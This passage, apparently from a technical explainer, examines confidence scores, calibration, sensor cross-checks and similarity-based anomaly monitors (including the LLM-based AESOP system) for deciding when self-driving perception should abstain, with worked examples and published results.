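Chow's rule treats the abstention penalty $d$ as a constant, but here it rises with the number of other cars that are abstaining. A threshold that is sensible on a normal day can be far too strict during a power cut, because what would normally be a thirty-second pause becomes a blocked junction. Robotaxis have also blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, which noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a remote service that handles each car separately.

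Waymo said that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It is giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars would then ask for help less often when help is scarce, which fits the argument for abstaining less when abstentions do more harm. But some of the extra decisions may be wrong. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that weekend, and a car would be mistaken to confidently treat one of those as a four-way stop.

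## Confidence scores and the errors they miss

A car may assign a high confidence score when it mistakes a junction controlled by a police officer for a four-way stop, and no reasonable threshold will then make it abstain. The errors a threshold catches depend on how the developer computes the score. The usual choices are the network's largest class probability, the margin between its two highest-scoring classes, disagreement among several networks, and the output of a selector trained to recognize errors.

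### Scores from a single network

The last layer of a sign reader produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The most common confidence score is the largest probability, $\max_k p_k$. It needs no extra computation, and Rabanser and Papernot chose it as their baseline because an earlier large comparison had found it hard to beat. The margin score is the largest probability minus the second largest. In the invented example below, the reader answers "50" all three times.

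| Reading | Logits for 50, 80 and 30 | Largest probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.5, 0 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| B | 4.0, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| C | 4.0, 2.9, 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The largest probabilities for A, B and C are 0.615, 0.624 and 0.600, so ranking by largest probability puts B first, then A, then C. Ranking by margin puts A last, because A is nearly a tie between 50 and 80. If most of a sign reader's errors are mix-ups between two similar signs, the margin should catch more of them. Choosing the better score for a given sign reader requires labelled data.

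Both scores can miss unfamiliar inputs because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit, for example, doesn't change its output. A picture that barely resembles any sign can therefore score as high as a perfect photograph of one if the top class leads the others by the same amount. This is one reason developers also use similarity scores for unfamiliar inputs.

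### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a group of networks, typically five, that a developer trains on the same task from different random starting points. With $M$ networks, the ensemble's probability for class $k$ is the average

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

and a simple measure of disagreement is the share of networks whose top class differs from the majority's. Suppose all five give "50" a probability of 0.6 for one image. For another, three give it 0.98 and two give it 0.03. The average is 0.6 both times, but disagreement is zero for the first image and 40% for the second. The first sign is probably hard to read for any network. The second is clear to each network separately, and they have learned different things about it.

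Rabanser and Papernot compared scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using three sizes of network. Averaging the predictions of five networks brought the risk-coverage curve closer to the ideal than any other method they tried, but the car has to run all five for every image. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, combines the predictions of versions saved during a single training run, which at least avoids training several networks. In both methods, the combined models learn from the same images and labels, so they can all make the same error with little disagreement.

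### Selectors that learn from errors

A developer can also train a network to predict when the answer is wrong. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, does this jointly with the main task. One output of the network gives the answer $f(x)$, and another gives a value $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 for accepting it. For a chosen coverage $c$, training minimizes

$$\hat R(f,g) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; c - \hat\Phi(g)\big)^2$$

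where $\hat R$ and $\hat\Phi$ are the selective risk and coverage on the training images and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for answering too rarely. Without the penalty, the network could reduce its risk by accepting almost nothing. A third output has to answer on every image, so that the network keeps learning from the ones it would reject. The selector suits the coverage chosen in advance, and a carmaker that buys a finished perception module cannot retrain it this way.

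Corbière leaves the classifier as it is and trains a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. Suppose reading A was wrong and the sign showed 80. The classifier's largest probability is 0.62, but it gave the true class only 0.37, and this lower number is a much better warning of the error. The true class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet has to estimate this number from the image. In tests on image classification and segmentation, it detected errors better than the standard scores.

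The best illustration of what a learned selector adds at a low risk tolerance comes from outside driving. In 2022, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer written questions about everyday photographs. They trained a selector on 86,000 questions that the models had not seen in training. These are the coverages for their most accurate model, which answered about 72% of the questions correctly without abstaining:

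| Score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 6.8% | 34.7% | 85.1% |
| The same after vector scaling | 13.1% | 37.1% | 85.2% |
| Learned selector | 16.3% | 39.5% | 85.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 68.5% | 74.6% | 89.7% |

At a tolerance of 20%, the choice of score hardly affects coverage. At 1%, the selector more than doubles coverage but still reaches less than a quarter of what a perfect ranking would allow. Accuracy was a poor predictor of coverage at low tolerances. With softmax scores, a model that was 2.55 points less accurate had slightly higher coverage at 1% risk.

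The selector also needed both the image and the question to assess whether an answer fitted. When Whitehead and colleagues gave it only one of them, its coverage at 1% risk was practically zero. A sign reader's selector that receives only a cropped picture of the sign may have similar trouble detecting errors that involve the sign's surroundings.

A learned selector is useful as a test even if it is never deployed in the car. According to Rabanser and Papernot, if a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own score can, the score's ranking can be improved. A team with a few thousand labelled readings can run this test with few additional resources, although failing to beat the score may only mean that the second model was too weak.

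### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if, among answers with a score of $t$, a fraction $t$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = t) = t$$

Calibration differs from good ranking. The hypothetical sign reader from the first section gets 950 of 1,000 signs right. If it gave every answer a score of 0.95, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining, because no threshold could separate the 50 errors from the correct answers.

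Squeezing the reader's original scores towards the middle, by contrast, ruins their calibration but keeps their ranking, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. If a software update turned 0.99 into 0.90 and nobody adjusted a threshold of 0.90, coverage would fall to 60% from somewhere between 80% and 92%.

Calibration preserves the ranking only if it keeps different scores different. Histogram binning, a common calibration method, replaces all scores within an interval with one value. If every score of 0.99 or more became 0.995, the reader's 600 highest-scoring readings would be tied, and the developer could reduce coverage below 60% only by choosing among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason.

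Temperature scaling is harder to classify. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, which the developer picks so that the probabilities match the measured accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues left it out of their tests, saying that it cannot change the ranking. That is true with two classes, but with three the ranking can change. For the readings in the first table, $T = 2$ gives largest probabilities of 0.52 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.46 for C, so A moves from second place to first. The effect is usually small. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Rabanser and Papernot, temperature scaling improved calibration considerably but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged.

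Vector scaling, which gives each class its own scale, has produced conflicting results. It nearly doubled coverage at 1% risk in the question-answering tests, but Rabanser and Papernot recommend against it, citing tests by Le-Coz and colleagues in which it consistently worsened the ranking. Le-Coz and colleagues measured ranking over all answers, which may explain part of the difference. A developer would have to test vector scaling at the error tolerance that the function needs.

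Ranking is enough when a team sets its threshold by measuring errors on labelled data, because it can choose the threshold that gives the required risk. Calibration matters when the team calculates the threshold, as with the 2% threshold for emergency braking at $M/G$ = 50. If only one in 200 situations with a score of 2% contains a real hazard, the car brakes unnecessarily 199 times for each real hazard, instead of about 50. Calibration also matters when another part of the software uses the score, for example to weigh a camera against a radar.

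Scores that are calibrated overall may not be calibrated among the accepted answers. Suppose half the readings with a score of 0.90 are taken by day and half by night, and that the day readings are right 98% of the time and the night readings 82%. Together they are right 90% of the time, which matches the score. If a separate rule rejects dark images, the remaining readings still have a score of 0.90 but are right 98% of the time. A threshold on the score alone does not create this problem, because it keeps or drops all readings with the same score together. Fisch and colleagues train a selector to reject inputs whose confidence is unreliable. Their selector cut calibration error, averaged over coverages, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules. This should help most where later software relies on the scores.

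### A stop sign on a billboard

If an advertisement beside a main road includes a large, sharp picture of a stop sign, the sign reader returns "stop" with a probability of 0.99 and a wide margin over the next class. All five networks in an ensemble give the same answer, because the picture does look like a stop sign. A car that acts on this result brakes unnecessarily on a fast road.

The sign reader's output is correct in a sense, because its task was to identify the sign in the picture, but how the car should respond depends on whether the sign applies to its lane. If the people who labelled the test images marked this one as "stop", the reading counts as correct and improves the risk-coverage curve. Fixing this has to start with the labels, for instance by adding a class for signs that do not apply to traffic.

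With such labels, a selector could learn to reject the advertisement, but only if its input includes the surroundings. Size estimates and maps would also help. Real stop signs come in a few standard sizes, so a sign is suspicious if its distance and its size in the image imply that it is three metres wide. A map may show no junction nearby. Neither check is conclusive, since roadworks can put a genuine stop sign where the map has none. A mismatch therefore seems a better reason to abstain, or to slow gently, than to ignore the sign.

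### Two sensors that disagree

A camera may show a clear road while the radar shows something solid ahead. Both sensors' confidence scores can be high, and neither score reflects the conflict. The vehicle needs a rule for combining the two sensors' outputs, and which errors it misses depends on that rule.

Suppose that the camera and the radar each miss 5% of real hazards and report a hazard in 1% of clear situations, and that their errors are independent.

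| Rule | Missed detections | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brake if at least one reports a hazard | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Brake only if both report one | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Setting an abstention threshold involves a trade-off between missed detections and false activations. A second sensor partly eases this trade-off, because the car can slow gently when one sensor detects a hazard and brake hard when both do. Disagreement between the sensors can also reveal an error that the camera makes with full confidence, which no threshold on the camera's confidence score could catch.

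The assumption that the camera and radar miss hazards independently is generous. If the radar also misses 40% of the hazards that the camera misses, perhaps because both are poor at detecting small, distant objects, the first rule leaves 2% of hazards undetected, eight times the figure in the table. The cross-check also works only for errors that the other sensor can detect. If the camera mistakes a picture on a billboard for a real object, the radar can confirm only that something solid is there.

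### Objects without a box

An object detector can abstain only when it has produced an answer to withhold. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, there is nothing to withhold, and the rest of the software normally treats the space as empty.

Selective risk and coverage can look good even when a threshold makes a detector miss more pedestrians. In a hypothetical test with 100 pedestrians, a detector draws 92 boxes, of which 90 contain a pedestrian and two contain a post. A threshold then removes both posts and ten correct boxes. Selective risk over the boxes falls from 2.2% to zero at 87% coverage, but the number of undetected pedestrians doubles from 10 to 20. A developer must therefore count a detector's missed objects against a full list of the objects present.

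Detectors usually generate many candidate boxes and discard those with low scores. A lower cut-off can therefore recover a faint pedestrian, but it also lets through more posts mistaken for pedestrians. Some objects never produce a candidate, so the system needs uncertainty estimates for regions as well as for boxes. One approach divides the road ahead into small cells and labels each as free, occupied or unknown. The car may enter only cells that it has positive evidence to call free. A pedestrian the detector missed may then appear as a patch of unknown road, and coverage becomes the share of the relevant road that the system labels free or occupied.

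Segmentation networks already work pixel by pixel, and Corbière applied the learned confidence score to a street scene in the same way. A map based on one camera can still wrongly label a cell free with high confidence, so a cross-check by another sensor is valuable. Laser points above the road surface show that something is there, even if no network can classify it. However, the vehicle will also brake more often for steam, spray and plastic bags, because they reflect laser light too.

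Comparing successive images can also reveal missed detections. If a pedestrian had a box around her in the last ten images but has none in the next, she is probably still there. Software that keeps her earlier track can continue estimating her position for a second or so and treat the missing box as a missed detection.

### Evidence from successive frames

A car's perception system reads the same sign many times as the car approaches, and combining the readings should reduce errors. The difficulty is estimating how much confidence to place in the combined answer. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, addressed this problem in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*.

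The uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability $u$ that the sign recognizer's answer is wrong, without examining or changing the recognizer's inner workings. A decision tree sorts images by conditions such as rain or fog into groups with similar error rates, and the wrapper adds a margin for statistical uncertainty. Engineers can read the tree and question its branches, which is much harder with a neural network. A separate part checks whether the car is within the recognizer's intended area of use, for instance by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany.

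For a series of images, the wrapper stores each answer and its uncertainty until the car's tracking software moves on to another sign. It combines the stored answers into one, for instance by a simple majority vote. The tree also uses four facts about the series: the share of answers that agree with the combined one, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the agreeing answers.

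Take five invented readings of one sign, 80, 80, 50, 50 and 50, with uncertainties of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined answer is 50. Three fifths of the readings agree with it, there are two different answers, and the total certainty is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.6. Groß and colleagues compared their method with three simpler rules, which give very different results for this series:

| Rule | Uncertainty of the combined answer |
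|---|---|
| Multiply all uncertainties | 0.00024 |
| Take the smallest | 0.1 |
| Take the largest | 0.4 |

Multiplying the error estimates from separate images gives an error rate of about one in 4,000 for a sign that the reader called 80 twice. This is hard to believe, because multiplication assumes that errors in different images are independent, and dirt on the lens affects all of them. Taking the smallest estimate favours any that is overconfident, and taking the largest loses most of the benefit of repeated images. The tree needs no such formula because its estimates are based on how often series with a similar history ended in a wrong answer.

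The study used 1,307 recorded approaches to German traffic signs, each with 29 or 30 images. Groß and colleagues used 522 approaches for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for the final test. They added nine kinds of artificial disturbance, including darkness, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. Each calibration and test approach appeared in 28 versions, from which they took ten consecutive images.

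In the study, combining images made the answers more accurate, and the facts about the series improved the uncertainty estimates. The test set contains almost 11,000 series but only 392 physical signs, so it represents the variety of weather better than the variety of signs. The disturbances were also simulated, and real rain may affect a camera differently.

Repetition helps with errors that come and go, such as those caused by blur, but it makes a persistent error look more reliable. The billboard would produce ten identical answers out of ten and a total certainty close to the maximum of ten. The vehicle also keeps moving while it collects images. At ten images a second and 120 km/h, it travels 33 metres in ten images, which is usually acceptable for reading a speed limit but often too far for detecting a pedestrian.

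### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words, so they can abstain by writing "I don't know". In *AUTOTRUST*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested six such models, four of them trained specifically for driving, on driving scenes. One test used scenes with accidents, rain, night, snow or fog, and images with artificial noise. The models first had to answer, and in a separate run the prompt allowed them to decline if they had not seen relevant data in training.

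| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (general) | 65.6% | 82.1% |
| DriveLM-Agent (driving) | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| DriveLM-Challenge (driving) | 43.9% | 1.8% |
| EM-VLM4AD (driving) | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| Dolphins (driving) | 60.1% | 0.1% |

Neither extreme is much use in a car. If GPT-4o-mini would have given the same answers as in the run without abstention, it withheld correct answers to at least 58% of the questions. EM-VLM4AD was wrong almost two-thirds of the time and hardly ever abstained. Hua and colleagues do not report how many of the answers given were right when abstention was allowed, so these figures are not enough to calculate selective risk.

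The wording of the prompt seems to matter a great deal. In another test, on more ordinary scenes, the models were asked whether they were sure of their answers. LLaVA-v1.6 was wrong on about 46% of the questions and said it was sure of nearly all of those wrong answers. (The paper's text attributes this result to GPT-4o-mini, but its table shows LLaVA-v1.6.) Yet the same model abstained on four fifths of the unusual scenes when the prompt invited it to. DriveLM-Challenge, by contrast, expressed doubt about almost all of its answers but almost never abstained. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model's stated confidence looks like a poor basis for a threshold unless someone has checked it against labelled errors.

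These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) points to a related problem with comparing models. The study tested three models on the same 16 seven-second scenes with pedestrians close to the car. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat received only a structured description of each scene, while a version of GPT-4o with vision also received images. Each model rated the risk from 0 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as high.

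The model with images rated the largest share of scenes as high risk. All three models named pedestrians most often as the main danger. The next most common answer was rear-end collisions for DeepSeek-Chat, sideways conflicts for GPT-4o-mini and dense traffic for the model with images. Carvalho and colleagues found close agreement on five scenes, partial disagreement on six and strong disagreement on five.

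If a rating of 4 triggered a warning, the number of warnings drivers got on the same street would therefore depend on the model. This is the calibration problem again, and a developer who replaced one model with another would have to set the threshold again. Sixteen scenes are too few to estimate how large the difference is. The study also compared the models only with one another, not with a record of which scenes were truly dangerous, so the model that raised the alarm most often may have detected more of the real danger or may have overestimated the danger.

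## Similarity thresholds for unfamiliar scenes

A model can give its answer a high confidence score even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. A similarity score measures how closely the input resembles stored or training data, regardless of the answer. If that score falls below a threshold, the system treats the scene as unfamiliar and abstains or takes some other default action. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes two separate reasons to abstain. An input can be familiar but hard, like a blurred sign, or it can come from outside the training distribution.

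### Familiar scenes read wrongly and odd scenes read correctly

A similarity threshold can accept a wrong reading and reject a correct one. Suppose the sign reader mistakes a dirty 80 for a 50 on a road that the test cars have driven hundreds of times. The threshold accepts the reading because the scene is familiar. On another road, the reader gets a clean speed-limit sign right, but the threshold rejects the reading because there is an elephant next to the sign, which makes the scene unfamiliar.

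The invented sign reader makes 50 errors in 1,000 readings. Suppose 950 readings come from familiar scenes and include 38 of the errors, while the other 50 come from unfamiliar scenes and include 12. The error rate is 4% in familiar scenes and 24% in unfamiliar ones, so similarity helps predict errors. But rejecting every unfamiliar scene only lowers selective risk from 5.0% to 4.0%, at 95% coverage. A confidence threshold of 0.80 lowered it to 2.2% at 92% coverage.

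A similarity threshold is therefore a weak filter for errors on test data from ordinary roads. It is mainly useful for inputs that the test data doesn't contain, where nobody has checked whether the confidence score still works.

### How AESOP sets its threshold

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a monitor for drones and self-driving cars that compares the current scene with a store of ordinary experience. It does this using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar things get lists pointing in similar directions.

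To build the store, the developer collects observations from trips where the vehicle behaved safely. In the text version of AESOP, an object detector names the objects in each image, software puts the names into a short description of the vehicle's task, and a language model turns the description into an embedding $e_i$. In the image version, a model called CLIP computes the embedding directly from the image.

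While the vehicle is moving, the monitor computes the embedding $e_t$ of the current observation and looks for the most similar stored one. The simplest anomaly score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The minus sign makes the score higher for stranger observations. Suppose the store contains the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A new observation at (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.80 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five nearest stored items instead of one.

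The threshold comes from the stored observations themselves. The developer scores each one against all the others, leaving it out of the store because it would otherwise match itself perfectly. The threshold is the $\alpha$ quantile of these leave-one-out scores:

$$\tau = \min\Big\{q : \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : s(e_i;\text{ store without } e_i) \le q\} \ge \alpha\Big\}$$

With 1,000 stored observations and $\alpha$ = 95%, $\tau$ is the 950th score in ascending order. The monitor flags any new observation that scores above $\tau$.

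### One false alarm every two seconds

A threshold set at the 95% quantile flags about one observation in twenty even if the new trip is just like the stored ones. At ten observations a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. Successive images resemble each other, so the flags would probably come in bursts, such as five seconds of alarm in every hundred.

For one flagged observation an hour, $\alpha$ would have to be 1 − 1/36,000, or about 99.997%. A store of 36,000 observations would then have only one above the threshold, which is far too few to set it reliably. The developer could instead require flags on several successive images, but this has limited benefit because the errors are not independent, as with repeated readings of a sign. Sinha and colleagues mention conformal prediction as a way to add a formal guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

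A higher quantile also lets more real anomalies through. In a text-only test about an air taxi, Sinha and colleagues found that raising the quantile from 75% to 95% increased the accuracy of one version from 83% to 94%. But accuracy weights false alarms and missed anomalies equally, so this doesn't mean that 95% is right for a car.

### Results in simulated driving

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The two kinds of anomaly were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, both modelled on documented failures of self-driving cars.

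| Monitor | Anomalies flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral text embeddings, true object labels | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet text embeddings, true object labels | 69% | 5% |
| CLIP image embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the object detector | 40% | 13% |

Mistral is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 64 times as many as MPNet. GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images, classified each scene as anomalous or not without using a store. The two best embedding methods matched or beat GPT-4V overall, with half as many false alarms.

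This is encouraging because confidence scores miss errors like the billboard. But the text embeddings relied on object labels that Sinha and colleagues had corrected. With the detector's own labels, accuracy was at most 70%. The detector often described ordinary stop signs in the simulator as "images of stop signs", which made them hard to distinguish from the billboard. A detector trained on real photographs may do better on real roads. Still, the 95% figure depends on labels that reliably distinguish a sign from a picture of one, and a detector that could produce them would already solve much of the billboard problem.

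### New routes and near-duplicate images

In the main test, the store included ordinary images from the same routes on which the anomalies appeared. Sinha and colleagues then rebuilt the store using only routes that never passed the anomalous objects. CLIP's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, and Mistral's from 5% to 19%. CLIP flagged 99% of the anomalies, but this is less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the ordinary images.

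The likely reason is that CLIP's embeddings mix what is in a scene with how it looks. An unfamiliar street has different buildings, trees and light, so its images are further from the stored ones even when nothing unusual is happening. A text description such as "a car, a traffic light and a stop sign" leaves out most of these differences, so it can be the same for both streets.

The leave-one-out calculation can hide this problem. A test car that stores ten images a second at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between images. When the developer leaves one image out, the store still contains the images taken just before and after it, which are almost copies of it. The invented figures below show the effect.

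| Source of the nearest stored image | Typical similarity | Similarity that 95% of images exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The same drive | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Another drive on the same road | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| A different road | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Leave-one-out scoring would set the threshold at a similarity of 0.97. If the developer then tests it on images picked at random from the same drives, about 5% fall below the threshold, as planned, but almost every image from a new road does too. Using the five nearest stored images instead of one barely helps, since all five may come from the same second of driving.

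The remedy is to score each stored image without using any others from the same drive, or preferably from any drive on the same road. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 0.84. But anomalies with similarities between 0.84 and 0.97 now pass, so the monitor detects fewer anomalies than the original test suggested. Near-duplicates also inflate the apparent size of the store. An hour of driving yields 36,000 images but perhaps only a few hundred distinct scenes, and the reliability of the quantile is limited by roughly the number of scenes.

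### Deciding whether an anomaly matters

Many anomalies are harmless, including the elephant as long as it stays tethered. AESOP therefore has a second, slower stage. When the fast monitor flags a scene, a large language model receives a description of it and a list of possible recovery manoeuvres. The model either lets the vehicle continue or chooses one of the manoeuvres.

Sinha and colleagues tested this stage on written air-taxi scenarios. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a recovery manoeuvre in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without it, the figures were 65% and 6%. Llama 2, a much smaller model, called for one in 52% and 46%, which is not much better than chance. The driving test could not evaluate this stage because every anomaly in it required intervention.

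Reasoning also takes time. Sinha and colleagues measured the delays on the drone's hardware, a small Nvidia computer. It ran the embedding models itself and sent queries to the GPT models over the internet. The last column shows how far a car would travel during each delay.

| Step | Average time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and MPNet | 0.05 s | 2 m |
| Object detector and Mistral | 0.35 s | 12 m |
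| GPT-3.5, step by step | 3.1 s | 103 m |
| GPT-4, step by step | 18.9 s | 629 m |

MPNet, the fastest monitor, could keep up with ten observations a second but flagged only 69% of the driving anomalies. Mistral, the most accurate, flagged 95% but could process only about three a second on that computer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and both hardware and models have improved since.

### Keeping an escape route open

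AESOP's planner is designed to keep recovery manoeuvres possible until the slow model selects one. Otherwise, a car that keeps its speed for three seconds while the model runs may pass the last exit.

At every time step, the planner computes the normal route and a recovery route to each of several safe places, such as alternative landing sites for a drone, or a lay-by or the hard shoulder for a car. The recovery routes must be identical for the first $K$ seconds, where $K$ is the longest time the slow model should need. When the monitor flags a scene, the vehicle starts along this shared stretch, which usually means slowing down. Once the slow model has finished, the vehicle follows the selected recovery route or resumes its normal route.

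Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle always has at least one safe place within reach and reaches the one chosen within a fixed time. They assume that the vehicle moves according to the planner's equations, that a recovery route exists at the start, and that the slow model returns its output within $K$.

All the evidence for the planner comes from drones. In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, it always brought the drone to the chosen landing site. A planner that kept recovery routes available but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning a recovery only after the model had responded succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone, with $K$ set to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for GPT-3.5 to answer 95% of 500 trial queries. No answer arrived late in the experiments, but based on the trials, about one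 in twenty would be expected to over a longer period.

This is difficult to transfer to a car. The real drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second and could hover while it waited. A car at 120 km/h covers 143 metres in 4.3 seconds, and slowing down in a motorway lane is itself risky. With a false alarm every two seconds on average and a 3.1-second wait for each answer, the car would also spend about 60% of its time waiting for the slow model. The share would be lower if the alarms came in bursts, but the monitor would still need a quantile far above 95% before anyone could use this planner in traffic.

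### Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and autoencoders

AESOP searches for the nearest neighbours in its store, but developers can also summarize the store with a distribution. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the stored embeddings:

$$D(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu)}$$

The distance from the mean is measured in standard deviations. Suppose an embedding has one number for brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and an unrelated one for clutter, with a standard deviation of 1. An image that differs from the mean only in brightness, by 5 units, has a distance of 0.5, but one that differs only in clutter, also by 5 units, has a distance of 5.

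Measuring an image's distance from the mean of the stored images is quick and needs little memory, but it treats the data as a single cluster. If half the stored images were taken at night, with a brightness of −10, and half by day, with a brightness of +10, the mean is 0. A dusk image with a brightness of 0 then counts as perfectly familiar, although nothing in the store is like it. A nearest-neighbour search would put it 10 units from the closest stored image. But the search requires keeping all the stored embeddings, and a single strange image in the store makes every similar one look familiar. Averaging the distance over several neighbours reduces the effect of a single strange image.

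An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, which should be larger for images unlike the training data. SMIRK, a research prototype for pedestrian emergency braking, uses this method. The error adds up over all pixels, so a small object contributes little. A piece of lost cargo 50 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1% of a 2048 by 1024 pixel image. Thick fog can be easy to rebuild because it is uniform, so it may score as more familiar than a busy but ordinary street.

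*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity scores on street scenes. The monitors used the Cityscapes training images as the store and were tested on Lost and Found, a set of real photographs with small obstacles on the road. The table gives the share of these unfamiliar images that each monitor missed at a threshold that, as in AESOP, accepts 95% of ordinary images.

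| Score | CLIP embeddings | Grounding DINO embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to all stored images | 24% | 47% |
| Mixture of bell-shaped distributions | 23% | 32% |
| Normalizing flow | 37% | 16% |

Grounding DINO is an object detector trained on images and text. A Gaussian mixture extends the Mahalanobis distance from one cluster to several. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns the shape of the distribution. The flow gave the best result with one type of embedding and the worst with the other, so a developer has to choose the score and the embedding together.

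The embedding seems to matter even more. A nearest-neighbour search on the features of an ordinary segmentation network missed 78% of the unfamiliar images, more because of the features than the search method. With autoencoder embeddings, every score that Keser and colleagues tried missed more than 65%, although they did not test reconstruction error. In the air-taxi test by Sinha and colleagues, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance were within about 5 percentage points of each other for most language models once the store was nearly complete. With a small store, averaging over three to ten neighbours worked better than using the single nearest one or, for most models, the Mahalanobis distance.

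### How well familiarity predicts errors

Keser and colleagues also checked whether a vehicle benefits from rejecting unfamiliar images. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, and ran them on images from India. They then kept only the images most similar to Cityscapes. The table gives the results for one network. Overlap measures how well the predicted area of each class matches the true one.

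| Images kept | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% |

Overlap improves at every step, and two other networks showed the same trend. Familiarity therefore predicts errors, but discarding three quarters of the images raised overlap by less than 6 percentage points, a small gain for so much lost coverage.

Keser and colleagues chose the images by their rank among the Indian ones, not with a threshold set on Cityscapes. In a separate test of the same monitor, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images rejected practically every Indian one. A car using that threshold would have abstained in nearly all of these scenes, including those where its segmentation was no worse than usual. An operator could use such a monitor to detect that the car has left its operational design domain, but not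 to separate good segmentations from bad ones there.

### Stored examples as a check on the answer

Stored data can also help judge the answer itself. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a vision-language model should withhold a caption or label. The method, memory-augmented selective prediction, needs no extra training and no access to the model's inner workings.

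The simple version embeds the image and the caption with a second model, similar to CLIP, and abstains if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is low. Sarkar and colleagues found these similarities too noisy, and systematically higher or more variable in some classes than in others. Their method retrieves the stored images most similar to the new one and averages the embeddings of their captions, giving closer matches more weight. It then compares the model's caption with this average instead of with the image.

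It then compares the caption with deliberately wrong alternatives, which it creates by swapping nouns. If $s_0$ is the similarity for the model's caption and $s_k$ runs over the caption and its alternatives, the final score is

$$\frac{e^{s_0/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score reacts to differences. Suppose the model's caption is "a truck carrying traffic lights", with a similarity of 0.80, and the only alternative is "a truck carrying ladders". With $T$ = 0.05, the final score is 0.98 if the alternative has a similarity of 0.60, but only 0.60 if the alternative has a similarity of 0.78. The same raw similarity can thus lead to an answer in one case and an abstention in the other.

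With captions from the model Qwen-2.5-VL, the two changes reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.102 to 0.066 on a standard set of everyday photographs. On a test of pet breeds, the area fell from 0.169 to 0.114 with a large general store and to 0.076 with a store of pet images, but rose to 0.228 with a store of flower images, which is worse than with no store. This suggests that a vehicle using a store collected on sunny motorways could do worse in a snowy town than it would with no store. The main experiments covered everyday photographs and chest X-rays, not driving scenes, so the improvements may not carry over to the road.

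### Later monitors for driving

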